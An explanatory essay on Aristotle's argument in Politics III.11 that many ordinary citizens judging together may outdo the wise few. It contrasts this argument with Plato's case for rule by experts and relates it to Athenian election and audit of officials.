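# Aristotle's argument that the many can judge better than the wise few

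## Plato's case for rule by the wise and the Athens Aristotle knew

The argument that many ordinary people can judge better than a few excellent ones comes from Aristotle's *Politics*, written about 350 BC. In Book III, chapter 11, Aristotle asks who should hold supreme power in a city and finds some truth in the answer "the many". He argues that people who are unremarkable individually may be better together than the few best. He later adds that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge, since the person who lives in a house may judge it better than the builder. Both arguments bear on the claim, which his teacher Plato had made at length, that ruling is a matter of knowledge and belongs to those who have it.

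In this report, the many (in Greek *plēthos* or *hoi polloi*) are the body of ordinary citizens, none of them individually outstanding. The few best are the citizens who individually surpass the rest in excellence (*aretē*, goodness of character, which older translators render as "virtue") and in practical wisdom (*phronēsis*, the ability to judge well what should be done). Pooling is any way of combining many people's judgments into one. Aggregation combines them by counting or averaging, with or without discussion beforehand. Deliberation combines them by exchanging reasons and evidence before a decision. A person's competence is the probability, *p*, of judging a given question correctly. People judge independently when one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. A check is a power to judge, reject or remove a decision-maker without making the decisions oneself.

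The two sides of the dispute are now called epistemic democracy and epistocracy. According to *Classical Athens as an Epistemic Democracy*, a chapter in a Brill companion to the reception of Athenian democracy, theories of epistemic democracy base a democracy's legitimacy on its tendency to make good decisions, judged by some independent standard, as well as on the fairness of its procedures. Epistocracy is rule by those who know more, and Plato's philosopher-rulers are its first worked-out case.

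### The philosopher-rulers of the *Republic*

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930) is a long conversation in which Socrates, Plato's own teacher and the main speaker in most of his dialogues, designs a just city. In Book V he says that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy in earnest. Books VI and VII supply the reasons, which come to something like this:

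1. Ruling well takes knowledge of the good.
2. Only a few people can acquire that knowledge.
3. Where an activity takes knowledge, those who have it should direct the activity and those who lack it should not.
4. Only those who have the knowledge can judge whether someone else has used it well.
5. So the few who know the good should rule, and they should not have to answer to the rest.

Socrates argues openly for the claims about the good and about the few. He leaves unstated a third claim, that only people with knowledge can judge others who have it. Without this claim, nothing would stop the rest of the city from calling the philosophers to account.

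Plato has Socrates argue that knowledge of the good, rather than of war or finance, qualifies someone to rule, because all other knowledge is useless to a person who does not know what it is good for. Even the many people who would settle for seeming just, he says, want what is really good. Correct opinions are not enough, since a person who holds them without understanding is like a blind man who happens to be on the right road. When his companions press him to say what the good is, Socrates says that he lacks adequate knowledge of it and offers a comparison with the sun instead. No one else in the conversation claims to have this knowledge either.

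The training shows how few Plato expects to qualify. Candidates finish their compulsory gymnastics and face a first selection at about twenty and a second at thirty. They then spend five years on dialectic, or reasoned question and answer, and fifteen in military commands and other offices. At fifty the survivors, women among them, come to see the good itself and take turns governing. They own nothing privately, and they regard office as a chore that keeps them from philosophy. Socrates counts this reluctance as a safeguard because he thinks the best-run city is the one whose rulers least want to rule. All these protections depend on how the rulers are chosen and raised, and none gives the ruled a way to check them.

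Socrates compares the city to a ship to support the claim that those with knowledge should rule. The shipowner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but rather deaf and short-sighted. His sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, seize the stores and call the one true pilot useless. Plato does not think that ordinary people improve in company either. When they sit together in an assembly, a court or a theatre, their loud praise and blame overwhelm whatever a young man has learned in private. The professional teachers called sophists merely study the moods of the crowd, this "great strong beast", and call the result wisdom. Aristotle claims nearly the opposite, that the many are better when they meet.

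### The expert and the law in the *Statesman*

Plato returned to the subject in the *Statesman*, a later dialogue that EBSCO's *Statesman by Plato* places between the *Republic* and his last work, the *Laws*. In the dialogue (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), a visitor known only as the Stranger questions a young man also named Socrates. The Stranger treats kingship as a science and asks who could possess it. They agree that a multitude could not. The young man thinks that even fifty or a hundred people in a city of a thousand could not, since such a city could not produce even fifty first-rate players of draughts, a board game. The Stranger concludes that right rule, if it occurs at all, will lie with one, two or very few people.

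That argument gives a reason to think that few individuals will master the whole science. Later in the dialogue, the Stranger treats as already settled the stronger claim that the people as a body cannot have it either. But neither speaker asks how well a thousand middling draughts players would play if they conferred over each move. Aristotle's argument about the many addresses this question of how well people can judge together.

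The *Statesman* justifies the expert ruler's powers by comparing him to a physician. A physician who cuts or burns us is still a physician, with or without our consent and whether or not he follows a textbook, so long as his skill makes us healthier. By the same reasoning, true rulers may govern willing or unwilling subjects, with or without laws, and may even kill or banish citizens for the city's good. Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator, described such rulers in his introduction to the dialogue as "irresponsible to their subjects", meaning that they are not accountable to them.

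The young man accepts nearly all of this but balks at government without laws. The Stranger replies that people and circumstances differ and human life keeps changing, so no simple rule can fit every case. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who forbids questions even when someone has thought of something better. A trainer gives a whole class the same exercises only because he cannot attend to each body separately. If a doctor left written instructions but came home early and found that the weather had changed, it would be absurd for him to consider himself bound by them.

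Plato has the Stranger imagine patients and passengers who are tired of mistreatment by doctors and sea captains. They call an assembly where anyone may speak about drugs or steering, and they carve the majority's opinions on tablets as permanent rules. Each year they pick captains and physicians by lot, and at the end of the year juries, also picked by lot, try them for any departure from the tablets. Another law forbids research, and whoever breaks it faces a charge of corrupting the young. An Athenian jury had condemned the real Socrates to death on that charge in 399 BC. The young man agrees that under such rules every art would perish.

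The Stranger adds that an ignorant official who set the written laws aside for profit or favour would do more harm than the laws themselves, because laws at least draw on long experience and the advice of people who thought hard about them. Where there is no true expert, the second-best course is therefore to let nobody break the law at all. Cities have no such expert, he says, because they do not produce kings as hives produce a ruler who stands out from birth. People also doubt that anyone could hold such power without abusing it, though the Stranger believes that they would welcome the true ruler if he came. He even marvels that some states have lasted so long under written rules and without knowledge. Plato's case for unaccountable expertise thus depends on an expert whom he does not expect to meet. It also leaves open how citizens who cannot judge the science of ruling would tell that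 ruler from the many impostors the Stranger warns about.

### The institutions of Athens

The Stranger's joke works because it only slightly exaggerates how Athens was governed. Any adult male citizen could attend the assembly, speak and vote on war, treaties and public money. A council of 500, chosen by lot each year with fifty men from each of ten tribes, prepared the assembly's business. The Athenians also chose juries by lot. These commonly had 201 to 501 citizens, who voted without conferring. The Athenians held elections for work that clearly took skill, above all for the ten generals. Every official faced an audit (*euthyna*, literally a "straightening") on leaving office, when citizens could bring complaints against him. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were excluded from all these roles. Aristotle, who came from Stagira in the north, lived in Athens as a resident foreigner and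 could not vote there.

Aristotle's definition of a citizen still fits Athens closely. He defines a citizen in the strict sense as someone who shares in judging and in office, and he counts sitting on a jury or in the assembly as office of an indefinite kind. He says it would be ridiculous to deny that jurors and those who attend the assembly govern, since they hold the power. He concedes that the definition suits a democracy best, since in Sparta and Carthage particular magistrates decide lawsuits.

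In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says he is puzzled by how the Athenian assembly takes advice. It sends for builders when it discusses a building and for shipwrights when it discusses ships. If anyone else offers advice, however rich or well-born, the crowd laughs and shouts until he gives up. But when the assembly discusses how to govern the city, a smith, a shoemaker or a merchant may speak, and nobody asks who taught him. Socrates infers that the Athenians think political skill cannot be taught.

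Protagoras, the most famous sophist of the age, answers with a story and then an argument. In the story, the titan Prometheus steals fire and the crafts for human beings. They can now feed and house themselves, but whenever they gather in cities they wrong one another, and so they scatter and die. Zeus therefore sends Hermes to bring them respect and justice. Hermes asks whether to distribute these like medicine, where one expert serves many laymen, or to give them to everyone. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few have a share.

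Protagoras next argues, without appealing to the gods, that people can learn to be just. Everyone punishes injustice, though nobody punishes ugliness, and sensible people punish to deter, which presupposes that justice can be learned. Nurses, parents, schoolmasters, poets and the laws all teach it, so asking who teaches virtue is like asking who teaches Greek, which children learn from everyone around them. He imagines a city that could survive only if all its members played the flute, and where they all corrected one another's playing from childhood. Some would still play better than others, but all would be competent compared with people who had never played. In the same way, the most unjust person brought up under laws would look like a master of justice among savages.

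Protagoras's argument only partly answers the case for philosopher-rulers. If political judgment consists mainly of justice and good sense, the argument gives every citizen a claim to speak and makes the comparison with medicine doubtful. It does not show that ordinary citizens judge as well as the best. Protagoras claims to be a little better than others at teaching virtue, and shortly before giving the argument he remarks that the multitude notice practically nothing and repeat what their leaders tell them. He also does not say that citizens' shares of justice amount to more when combined. Aristotle too gives each of the many a share of excellence and practical wisdom, but he goes on to ask what happens when people combine their shares.

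### Six constitutions and a set of puzzles

Before asking who should rule, Aristotle sorts constitutions by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common interest or their own.

| Who rules | For the common interest | For the rulers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| The many | Polity (*politeia*, simply "constitution") | Democracy |

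The Stranger in the *Statesman* had classified constitutions in a similar way, but he separated the good forms from the bad by whether they obeyed the law. Aristotle separates them by whether they serve the common interest. He then corrects his own scheme: wealth and poverty distinguish oligarchy from democracy, and numbers are incidental, since the rich happen to be few and the poor many. By "democracy" he therefore means the poor ruling in their own interest, and a defence of the judgment of the many is not automatically a defence of that. He also remarks that one man or a few may be outstanding in excellence, but that a large body can hardly reach perfection in every kind of excellence and does so, if at all, in the military kind. His argument in III.11, only four chapters later, has to overcome this doubt.

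Aristotle then works through a series of puzzles. He says that someone who studies a subject philosophically should leave nothing out, so he lists the candidates for supreme power and looks for what is wrong with each. If the poor rule, they may vote themselves the property of the rich, and if the rich rule, they may plunder the people, which is just as unjust. If the good rule, they hold every office, and since offices are honours, everyone else goes without honour. Rule by the one best man excludes still more people. Giving power to the law instead doesn't remove the difficulty, since laws can favour the rich or the poor. He then turns to the view that the many should rule, and says cautiously that it has its difficulties but seems to contain some truth. This method tends to produce partial verdicts. Aristotle thinks that each side in the quarrel is right about a part of justice, and he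 tries to say which part.

### How far Aristotle is answering Plato

In Book II of the *Politics*, Aristotle openly criticises the *Republic*, partly because Socrates makes the same people rulers permanently. Aristotle thinks this is dangerous because it breeds faction even among men of no standing, and far more among spirited and warlike ones. The philosophers of the *Republic* do take turns ruling, but only with one another, so the complaint still applies to them as a class. His objection about honour in Book III is similar, as is his warning in III.11 that a city that excludes its many poor from office fills itself with enemies.

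III.11 does not name Plato, Socrates or any dialogue, so the case for reading it as a reply to Plato rests on its contents. Aristotle considers the objection that only a physician can judge a physician, which is the unspoken premise of the *Republic*, and he applies it to the election and audit of officials, the practices that the Stranger mocked. Doctors and pilots were stock examples in Greek argument, which makes the overlap weaker evidence. Still, Aristotle had studied under Plato, and when he defended popular audits against the comparison with medicine, he almost certainly remembered that he had met it in Plato.

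But the few best in Aristotle's argument are good and practically wise citizens, whom he does not credit with a philosopher's knowledge of the good. Showing that the many can outdo them would therefore not show that the many can outdo someone who has the science the Stranger describes. Aristotle stays closer to Plato on practical wisdom than his defence of the many might suggest. In III.4 he reserves it for rulers and allows subjects only true opinion, comparing the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to the player who uses the flute. But he expects free and equal citizens to take turns ruling and being ruled, and to learn to command by first obeying, as a cavalry general does. He says people used to accept this rotation as natural but now cling to office for the profits, as if they were invalids whom only office kept in health.

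## The first argument: many people together may judge better than the few best

Aristotle's case for the many takes up only about two dozen lines of Greek. It opens cautiously, though translators differ on how. In Jowett's version, Aristotle says the view that the many should rule is "not free from difficulty", though it seems to contain "an element of truth". In Harris Rackham's, he grants that the view may have some justification. In Hatzistavrou's *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many* (2021), he admits that it creates some puzzlement.

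Aristotle then says it is possible that the many, none of whom is an excellent man (*spoudaios*), are still better than the few best when they come together, "not individually but collectively". Jowett's translation, "may very likely be better", is too strong because the Greek verb expresses only possibility. The claim applies to the many only when they meet, and Aristotle does not say what they do then. It also applies to them only as a body, so it does not require any single citizen to become wiser by attending.

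Aristotle argues that each of the many has some share of excellence and practical wisdom, and that these shares combine when the people meet. The word for "share", *morion*, ordinarily means a part, and here it could mean a little of every good quality or one quality without the others, such as courage without moderation. A few lines later Aristotle uses the same word for a part of a poem, which suggests distinct parts. Either way, he must mean something short of full excellence, because he argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody has practical wisdom without all the virtues of character, and in *Politics* III.4 he allows subjects only true opinion, not practical wisdom.

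It is also unclear how shares of excellence add up. Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, points out that wealth and votes are easy to add, but virtue is much harder. He complains that earlier interpreters don't explain what happens in the assembly to make virtue and practical wisdom appear out of nowhere. In Book II, Aristotle criticises Plato's city by remarking that an even number can have odd parts, but a city cannot be happy unless at least some of its people are. Risse takes this as support for the view that individuals must already tend towards a quality before anyone can credit the group with it.

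### The feast and the man with many hands

Aristotle offers four comparisons, beginning with a feast. He says that dinners to which many people contribute are better than dinners at one man's expense. If the comparison holds, people of modest means can together outdo a rich host. But Aristotle does not say why their dinner is better, and scholars still dispute whether he meant that it has more kinds of food or simply more food.

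Whether variety or quantity makes the shared feast better matters for politics. If it is variety, a thousand citizens with the same experience know little more than ten of them, and a small group with mixed experience might judge as well. If it is quantity, the larger number helps more, perhaps mainly as insurance, just as one burnt dish does not ruin a dinner with plenty of food. Hatzistavrou points out that variety alone does not make a good dinner, since the dishes could all be tasteless or unwholesome. A fair comparison of dinners also requires the same number of diners and enough food for each.

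A feast avoids the hardest part of a political decision, because nobody has to combine the dishes. Each diner takes what he likes, and a bad dish does little harm to the good ones. An assembly voting on war has to reach one answer that binds everybody, and a badly informed vote counts as much as a well-informed one. The contributors to a feast also produce it, whereas Aristotle wants to show that the many judge well, and being able to cook one dish each doesn't show that people can choose between two menus.

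Aristotle then says that the multitude becomes like one man with many feet, many hands and many senses, and that the same is true of its character and intelligence. In this comparison the many become a single agent, whereas the feast was only a collection of contributions. The comparison works best for the senses. Lookouts posted all around a ship see more than one lookout can, but twenty at the same rail see much the same thing, so variety seems to matter again. It works less well for feet, since extra feet would not help a man walk better unless something coordinated them.

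Aristotle does not say what would coordinate the many, and his own remarks in III.3 make this a serious omission. He observes there that the same people can form a tragic chorus or a comic one, and that the same notes can form a Dorian scale or a Phrygian one. By his own account, then, we cannot tell what the assembled people will be like just from knowing what each citizen brings.

The step from limbs to character raises a further problem. If citizens pool their courage and good sense, they presumably pool their greed and prejudice too. Madison, Hamilton and Jay made this point in the *Federalist Papers*, their essays defending the United States constitution. Risse quotes them as holding that whatever a collective body decides must be a compound of its members' errors and prejudices as well as their wisdom. To answer them, Aristotle would have to explain why good qualities should reinforce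 one another while faults cancel out, which his comparisons to a feast and a many-limbed man do not do.

### The audience that judges part by part

The audience is the only one of the four comparisons that is about judging. Aristotle says "this is why" the many are better judges of music and poetry, with different people judging different parts and all of them together judging the whole. He presents this as following from the many-limbed man, so Hatzistavrou uses the audience to interpret both that comparison and the feast, and reads them as being about variety.

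If the example holds, it shows that judging can be divided up like other work. Suppose that a tragedy includes a messenger's report of a sea battle. One spectator knows about metre, another has rowed in the fleet and can tell whether the report rings true, and another has an ear for the music. Even a very good critic will have gaps that such an audience fills. Hatzistavrou applies the idea to a decision about war, where one citizen may be the best judge of the city's own army, another of how to improve it and another of the enemy's strength. He argues that the many will judge the whole policy better only if four things are true:

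1. For each part of the question, someone among the many judges that part better than the excellent individual does.
2. People base their verdict on the whole on the part they judge best.
3. Between them they cover every part.
4. They want what is good for the city.

Aristotle states that the audience covers every part, and his remarks on painting suggest that someone can outdo the excellent individual on each part. He takes the other assumptions for granted. The assumption that people stick to what they know seems the most doubtful. Hatzistavrou illustrates how it could fail with citizens who know their own army well but vote for or against a war based on what they believe about the enemy's army.

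Even if all four conditions hold, somebody has to decide how much each part matters, and Hatzistavrou notes that Aristotle does not explain how. Suppose nine spectators compare two plays. Three are good judges of plot, three of verse and three of music. One play has a far better plot, and the other has slightly better verse and music. If everyone votes on the part they know, the second play wins by six votes to three. But Aristotle calls plot the soul of tragedy in the *Poetics*, and by that standard the first play may well be better. If so, the vote picks the wrong play because it counts the three parts equally, even though each spectator judges his own part correctly.

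Plato had already argued that knowing the parts is not enough. In his *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), an Athenian visitor asks whether someone who recognises a painted figure as a man, with all his proper parts, colours and shapes, can therefore tell whether the painting is beautiful. His companion replies that, if so, practically everyone would know which animals are beautiful. The visitor thinks that a critic must know what the work represents, whether it does so correctly and whether the artist has made it well. Aristotle comes close to agreeing in III.13 of the *Politics*. He says that a painter would not give an animal an oversized foot, however beautiful the foot was, and that a chorus-trainer would turn away a man who sang louder and more beautifully than all the rest. An audience could therefore approve of every part of a play, each spectator judging the part he knew, and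 still miss that the parts did not fit together.

### Why the painting favours the excellent individual

Aristotle introduces the painting after the word "but", and uses the painting to explain what good men have that each of the many lacks. He says that good men differ from any one of the many as beautiful people differ from plain ones and paintings from real things, because qualities that are usually scattered are combined in one person or picture. One real person's eye, or some other feature of somebody else, may still be more beautiful than the same feature in the picture.

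In the examples of the feast, the man with many hands and the audience, the many form the whole, but in the example of the painting, the excellent individual is the whole. He already combines in himself what the many can combine only by meeting, which explains why he is better than any one of them. It also suggests why the many, even as a group, may find it hard to surpass him. If a painting is beautiful because of how the painter has brought its features together, it is not enough for a crowd to include the finest eyes, nose and mouth, because there may still be no one in it with a beautiful face.

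A painter also selects what to combine. Cicero later told how the Greek painter Zeuxis chose five women as models for a picture of Helen of Troy so that he could take the best from each. An assembly that only counts votes does not select in this way. The comparison with painting supports the many only if they have a person or a procedure to pick out the best contributions and fit them together, and a person who could do that would be much like the excellent individual.

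Still, Aristotle's comparison with a painting gives some support to the many. Risse observes that the good man's advantage lies in having many strengths together, so he need not be supreme in every virtue. Someone in the crowd may know better on a particular point. Hatzistavrou takes the excellent citizen's advantage to be political understanding, which means grasping general principles and being able to explain decisions by them. The many have only experience, but experience can matter more in a given case. An excellent citizen may understand why no family should become too powerful but not notice that abolishing a certain tax would enrich one family. People who have done business with that family would be more likely to notice.

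On this reading, the many could do better on particular decisions even if, as a group, they did not understand the principles behind them. This makes good sense of Aristotle's "but", since it gives each side a different advantage. However, the reading is a reconstruction, because Aristotle does not contrast understanding with experience in these lines. Hatzistavrou takes that contrast from Aristotle's other works and from later chapters of the *Politics*.

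### Some multitudes and not others

Aristotle then limits the claim, saying it is unclear whether every people and every multitude can be superior to the few good people in this way. For some, he says, it is surely impossible, because the same argument would then apply to animals, and he asks how some multitudes differ from animals in practice. But he thinks the claim could still be true of a particular multitude.

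The remark is contemptuous, but it also tests the argument. A herd of cattle has more feet, eyes and ears than any man, so if numbers and senses were enough, the herd would be the better judge. Aristotle treats that result as absurd. The premise that each member has some share of excellence and practical wisdom rules it out, since meeting can only combine what people already have. A given people may or may not satisfy that premise.

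Aristotle does not say how large a share is enough. Later in the chapter he repeats the claim on condition that the people are not "too slavish", which sounds like a condition most free citizens would meet. Hatzistavrou's condition is stricter. He identifies the favoured multitude with the armed citizens who rule in a polity, because Aristotle said in III.7 that if a large body could excel in any virtue, it would be military virtue. The few best would then be the outstanding men of that same city, not the completely virtuous rulers of a true aristocracy. He reasons that if the many could surpass those rulers, their government would be better than aristocracy, but Aristotle ranks only absolute kingship above aristocracy.

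This is a good reason to think that "the few best" means the best available in an ordinary city. It is weaker evidence that the many are soldiers, since Aristotle mentions no soldiers in these lines and his one example of good collective judgment is an audience. Whichever multitude he had in mind, he concludes that some body of ordinary people could be better than the few best. A city that wanted to act on this conclusion would still have to find out whether its own citizens were good enough, and he offers no test for that.

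### Plato on audiences and crowds

Aristotle treats it as agreed that the many are good judges of music and poetry, but Plato had denied this. In Book II of the *Laws*, his Athenian visitor imagines a contest open to every kind of performer, with a prize for whoever gives the audience most pleasure. Small children would choose the puppet-show and older boys the comedy. Educated women, young men and most of the general public would choose the tragedy, while old men like the speakers would choose a recitation of Homer or Hesiod. The visitor concludes that the old men would be right. He accepts pleasure as the standard for music, but only the pleasure of the best and best-educated people, and ideally that of the one person who surpasses everyone in virtue and education.

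Aristotle's spectators disagree because they focus on different parts of a work, so their judgments can complete one another. Plato's spectators each judge the whole contest by what they enjoy, which varies with age and education. A vote among them would show little more than which group was largest. Variety therefore helps only if people notice different things about the same work and judge it by the same standard. Aristotle does not show that theatre audiences judged this way.

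Plato's visitor also argues that letting an audience judge can make the audience worse. In Sicily and Italy, he says, spectators awarded the prize by a show of hands. Poets therefore wrote to suit the audience's low taste, and the audience got worse, when it should have been hearing about characters better than its own. He thinks a proper judge should teach the spectators and needs the courage to resist their uproar. Aristotle considers a single verdict, in which people use whatever judgment they already have. If Plato is right, a crowd that judged tolerably at first could ruin its judgment over many verdicts, because the people who want its approval learn to flatter it.

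In Book III the visitor tells a similar story about Athens. At the time of the Persian wars, he says, the law kept hymns, dirges and other kinds of song apart. Educated people listened in silence, and attendants with rods kept the children and the crowd in order. Then gifted but ignorant poets began to mix the kinds, and taught that music had no standard except the listener's pleasure. Audiences grew noisy and sure of themselves, and what Plato calls a "theatrocracy", or rule by the audience, replaced the rule of the best in music. The belief that everyone knew everything then spread from music to politics, until people stopped obeying rulers, parents and finally the laws.

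Plato's complaint about popular audiences is doubtful as history. Sophocles and Euripides wrote most of their surviving plays for those audiences, after the Persian wars, so popular taste did not prevent great work. At Athens, judges picked by lot awarded the prizes while the audience shouted its views at them. But their verdicts were not always good, and in 431 BC Euripides' *Medea* came last of three.

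Plato also concedes that some crowds could judge music without disaster, which is not far from Aristotle's restriction to some multitudes. In Jowett's translation, Plato says that no fatal harm would have followed if the democracy that judged had consisted only of educated people. Bury's translation has "free men" instead, so the exact condition is uncertain. The two philosophers differ more over what can go wrong. Aristotle worries that people may have too little to contribute, while Plato also thinks that gathering in a crowd can make their judgment worse.

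Keum, in *Crowds and Crowdpleasing in Plato*, notes that readers have often taken Plato's images of crowds as an early warning about mobs or as a sign of his elitism. One of these images also raises a more precise difficulty for Aristotle. In the *Republic*, a crowd's uproar overwhelms a young man, and he ends up calling the same things honourable and shameful as everyone else does. Plato adds that if he resists, the crowd can punish him with fines, loss of civic rights or death. Aristotle's argument depends on each person contributing a share of his own. If the uproar makes a thousand people repeat the same opinion, their judgments are no longer independent, and the meeting loses the variety that was supposed to make it wise.

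Choosing better citizens would not remove this problem. The *Federalist Papers*, in another passage that Risse quotes, say that the Athenian assembly would still have been a mob if every citizen had been a Socrates. For electing a president, they propose that the electors vote separately in their own states, so that excitement could not spread among them. Athens had something similar in its courts, where jurors sat together but cast secret ballots. Aristotle's phrase "when they come together" describes these courts, but it also describes the assembly, where citizens usually voted by raising their hands in view of their neighbours.

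## The second argument: the user judges better than the maker

Even if some body of ordinary citizens can judge better than the few best, it does not follow that they should run everything. Aristotle next asks what power to give free citizens who are neither rich nor distinguished for excellence. He thinks it unsafe to let them hold the highest offices, because their dishonesty would lead them into crime and their folly into mistakes. But he also thinks it dangerous to give them nothing, since a city that shuts many poor men out of office will be full of enemies. He would therefore let them share in deliberating and judging. He says this is why Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens in the early sixth century BC, and some other lawgivers let the people elect and audit officials but not hold office as individuals.

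The fear of making enemies is a reason to give people some power whether or not they judge well. In Book II, Aristotle gives only this kind of reason for Solon's policy, saying that without the power to elect and audit officials, the people would have been slaves and enemies. In III.11 he adds that they are fit to use these powers, because they have sufficient perception when they meet, although each alone is an imperfect judge. This is a weaker claim than that they judge "better than the few best", but sufficient perception may be all that a check on officials requires. People who can tell a bad general from a tolerable one can remove the bad one without knowing how to command an army.

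### Solon's arrangement

Solon divided the citizens into four property classes. The *Athenian Constitution*, a history from Aristotle's school included in *The Complete Aristotle*, reports that members of the lowest class, the thetes, could not hold any office. The rule apparently remained formally in force for more than two centuries. Officials still asked each candidate his class, and no candidate would say he was a thete.

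Lockwood's *In Praise of Solon* argues that Aristotle saw election and audit as the best way to settle how far ordinary people should take part in government. It quotes a passage from Book VI of the *Politics* in which Aristotle recommends a similar system, where all the citizens elect, audit and sit on juries, while the greatest offices go to people with property or ability. Aristotle says that the people consent and do not envy the officials. The officials don't have to obey their inferiors, and they rule justly because others can call them to account. He adds that it is good for anyone to be answerable to others, because complete freedom to do as one likes leaves the bad element in every human being unrestrained.

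That last remark implies that audits are useful whether or not the auditors are wiser than the officials. An official who expects questions about the money has a reason not to steal it, even if the people asking could not do his job. Plato relied on the selection and upbringing of his rulers to keep them honest, but Aristotle assumes that even good men need to answer to someone.

Aristotle may have credited Solon with more than Solon did. Lockwood mentions the historian Mogens Herman Hansen's observation that only Aristotle, in the *Politics*, and the orator Isocrates say that Solon gave the people the power to elect and audit officials. In the *Athenian Constitution*, Solon fills offices by lot from candidates picked by the tribes, and each tribe puts forward ten men for the nine archonships, the chief magistracies. According to *Popular Sovereignty*, an article on early Athens, the aristocratic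 council of the Areopagus still presided over proceedings against officials even after Solon allowed appeals. This doesn't affect the argument much, since the arrangement could be good whoever invented it.

By Aristotle's day the Athenians elected only about one in twelve of their officeholders and chose the rest by lot, as Melissa Lane notes in Gresham College's *Democracy*. They elected their military commanders and, eventually, their chief financial officials. Lane (2024) quotes an anonymous ancient critic of the democracy, who said the people did not want generalships filled by lot because they knew they gained more when the most capable men held them. If he was right, ordinary Athenians already accepted, in war, Aristotle's division of labour.

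### Impure food mixed with pure

Aristotle uses another food comparison to show the benefit of including the many. When they mix with better citizens, they help the city, just as mixing impure food with pure makes the whole more useful than a small amount of the pure. He may have been thinking of something like coarse meal mixed with fine flour.

Hatzistavrou, following Christopher Bobonich, thinks this comparison conflicts with the first argument. If impure food nourishes people only when mixed with pure food, then the judgment of the many may benefit the city only when mixed with that of better citizens, and it cannot be superior by itself. To resolve the conflict, Hatzistavrou proposes that Aristotle has moved on to a separate puzzle and a different multitude, consisting mostly of the poor.

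The comparison is less flattering to the many than the shared feast, where they needed no help from the rich host. But Aristotle only compares the mixture with a little pure food, and does not say how a large amount of impure food would do on its own. So the comparison supports only the claim that the few best do better with the many than without them, which is weaker than the first argument's claim. It is enough to defend Solon's arrangement, but not a city in which the many ruled alone.

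Aristotle doesn't say where the mixing happens. Educated and wealthy Athenians sat in the assembly alongside everyone else, so he might mean that they improve its decisions. Or he might mean that able officials and the people who elect and audit them make a good government together. The food comparison fits the first reading better, because the ingredients go into one dish, but the sentence about Solon just before it fits the second.

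### The case for leaving judgment to experts

Aristotle then raises an objection to his own proposal. Judging whether a patient was treated correctly takes the same skill as treating the patient, and physicians have that skill. Physicians should therefore answer to physicians, and other people to their own peers. Aristotle uses the Athenian word for an audit here, so the argument clearly applies to officials. It also applies to elections, because choosing correctly takes knowledge too. Geometers should choose a geometer, and people who can steer should choose a pilot. Laymen may have some ability to choose in some occupations, but they do not choose better than those who know. It seems to follow that the many should neither elect officials nor audit them.

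The argument assumes that judging a piece of work takes the same knowledge as doing it. Aristotle first weakens this assumption by distinguishing three kinds of physician: the ordinary practitioner, the master who directs the treatment, and the person who has studied medicine. William Ellis's translation, *A Treatise on Government*, describes the last as someone who understands the science but never practises it. Aristotle says that we trust such educated people to judge no less than we trust the experts.

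This is plausible, since a good music critic may be a poor violinist, but it does little to support the many's claim to judge. A rower in the Athenian fleet had neither studied nor practised medicine. Aristotle also makes the remark in the middle of the objection, before he turns to elections. Someone who wanted to exclude the people could accept it and have officials answer to a panel of experts and well-read amateurs.

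Aristotle next replies by repeating his first argument. Each of the people may be a worse judge than those who know, but all of them together will be better, or at least no worse, unless they are too slavish. He now claims more than before, because he compares the many with experts and not just with good men. The examples in the objection show how hard this is to defend, since a thousand people who know no geometry do not gain a geometer's knowledge by meeting. The reply can work only where ordinary people each know something relevant, which may be true of choosing a general but is not true of checking a proof.

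Aristotle's final reply is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one, because people who lack the art can also recognise what it produces. The head of a household, who uses the house, judges it better than the builder. A pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. This argument does not depend on numbers, since a single tenant can know that the roof leaks. It could succeed even if the many judged no better together than individually.

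Aristotle leaves the reader to apply these examples to politics. Presumably the officials are the makers, and the citizens use what they make by living under it. But he says only that some arts are like this and does not argue that ruling is one of them. Marsilius of Padua applied the argument to lawmaking in 1324. There is a good case for including ruling among these arts. If the purpose of government is a good common life, as Aristotle believes, then the people who live that life have evidence about whether the government is succeeding, and an official's training cannot supply all of it.

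### Power in the court, not the juror

Aristotle also considers the objection that it seems absurd for inferior people to control more important matters than good people do. The election and audit of officials are the most important matters of all, yet a man of any age with little property can sit in the assembly that controls them, while treasurers and generals must meet a high property qualification. Aristotle answers that power belongs to the court, the council and the assembly as bodies, and that each juror, councillor or assembly member is only a part of one. He adds that the members' combined property is greater than that of the few people who hold high office.

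The point about property is useful against someone who thinks the rich should rule because they own more, since the many together own more than the rich few. It is less useful against someone who thinks a property qualification selects for ability or honesty, because the combined wealth of many small farmers does not give them a treasurer's experience. A rich treasurer also has property that the city can seize if money goes missing, whereas the city cannot fine an assembly.

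The claim that power belongs to the whole body has a drawback too. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, from 422 BC, an old juror boasts that jurors, unlike everyone else who holds power, never face an audit. Aristotle's answer helps explain why, since no single juror had decided anything. But it leaves the court that checks everyone else unchecked, although Aristotle has said that being answerable is good for anyone.

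### Plato's users are experts

Plato had already ranked the user above the maker. In Book X of the *Republic*, his Socrates distinguishes the arts of using, making and imitating. A painter can paint a horse's bit without knowing what makes a bit good. Even the smith who makes the bit does not know this, but the horseman does. Socrates says that the excellence of every implement, living thing and action depends on its use, so the user must know most about it from experience. A flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and what kind to make, and the flute-maker obeys. The player has knowledge, while the maker has only correct belief, which he gets from having to listen to the player.

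Aristotle's rudder example also has a precedent in Plato's *Cratylus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), a dialogue about whether names are correct by nature. Socrates says that a carpenter makes a good rudder only under a steersman's supervision. Likewise, the weaver judges the shuttle and the lyre-player judges the lyre. Socrates then asks who should supervise the lawgiver, whom he imagines as the maker of names, and judge the finished work. The answer is again the user, but here the user is the dialectician, the person skilled at asking and answering questions.

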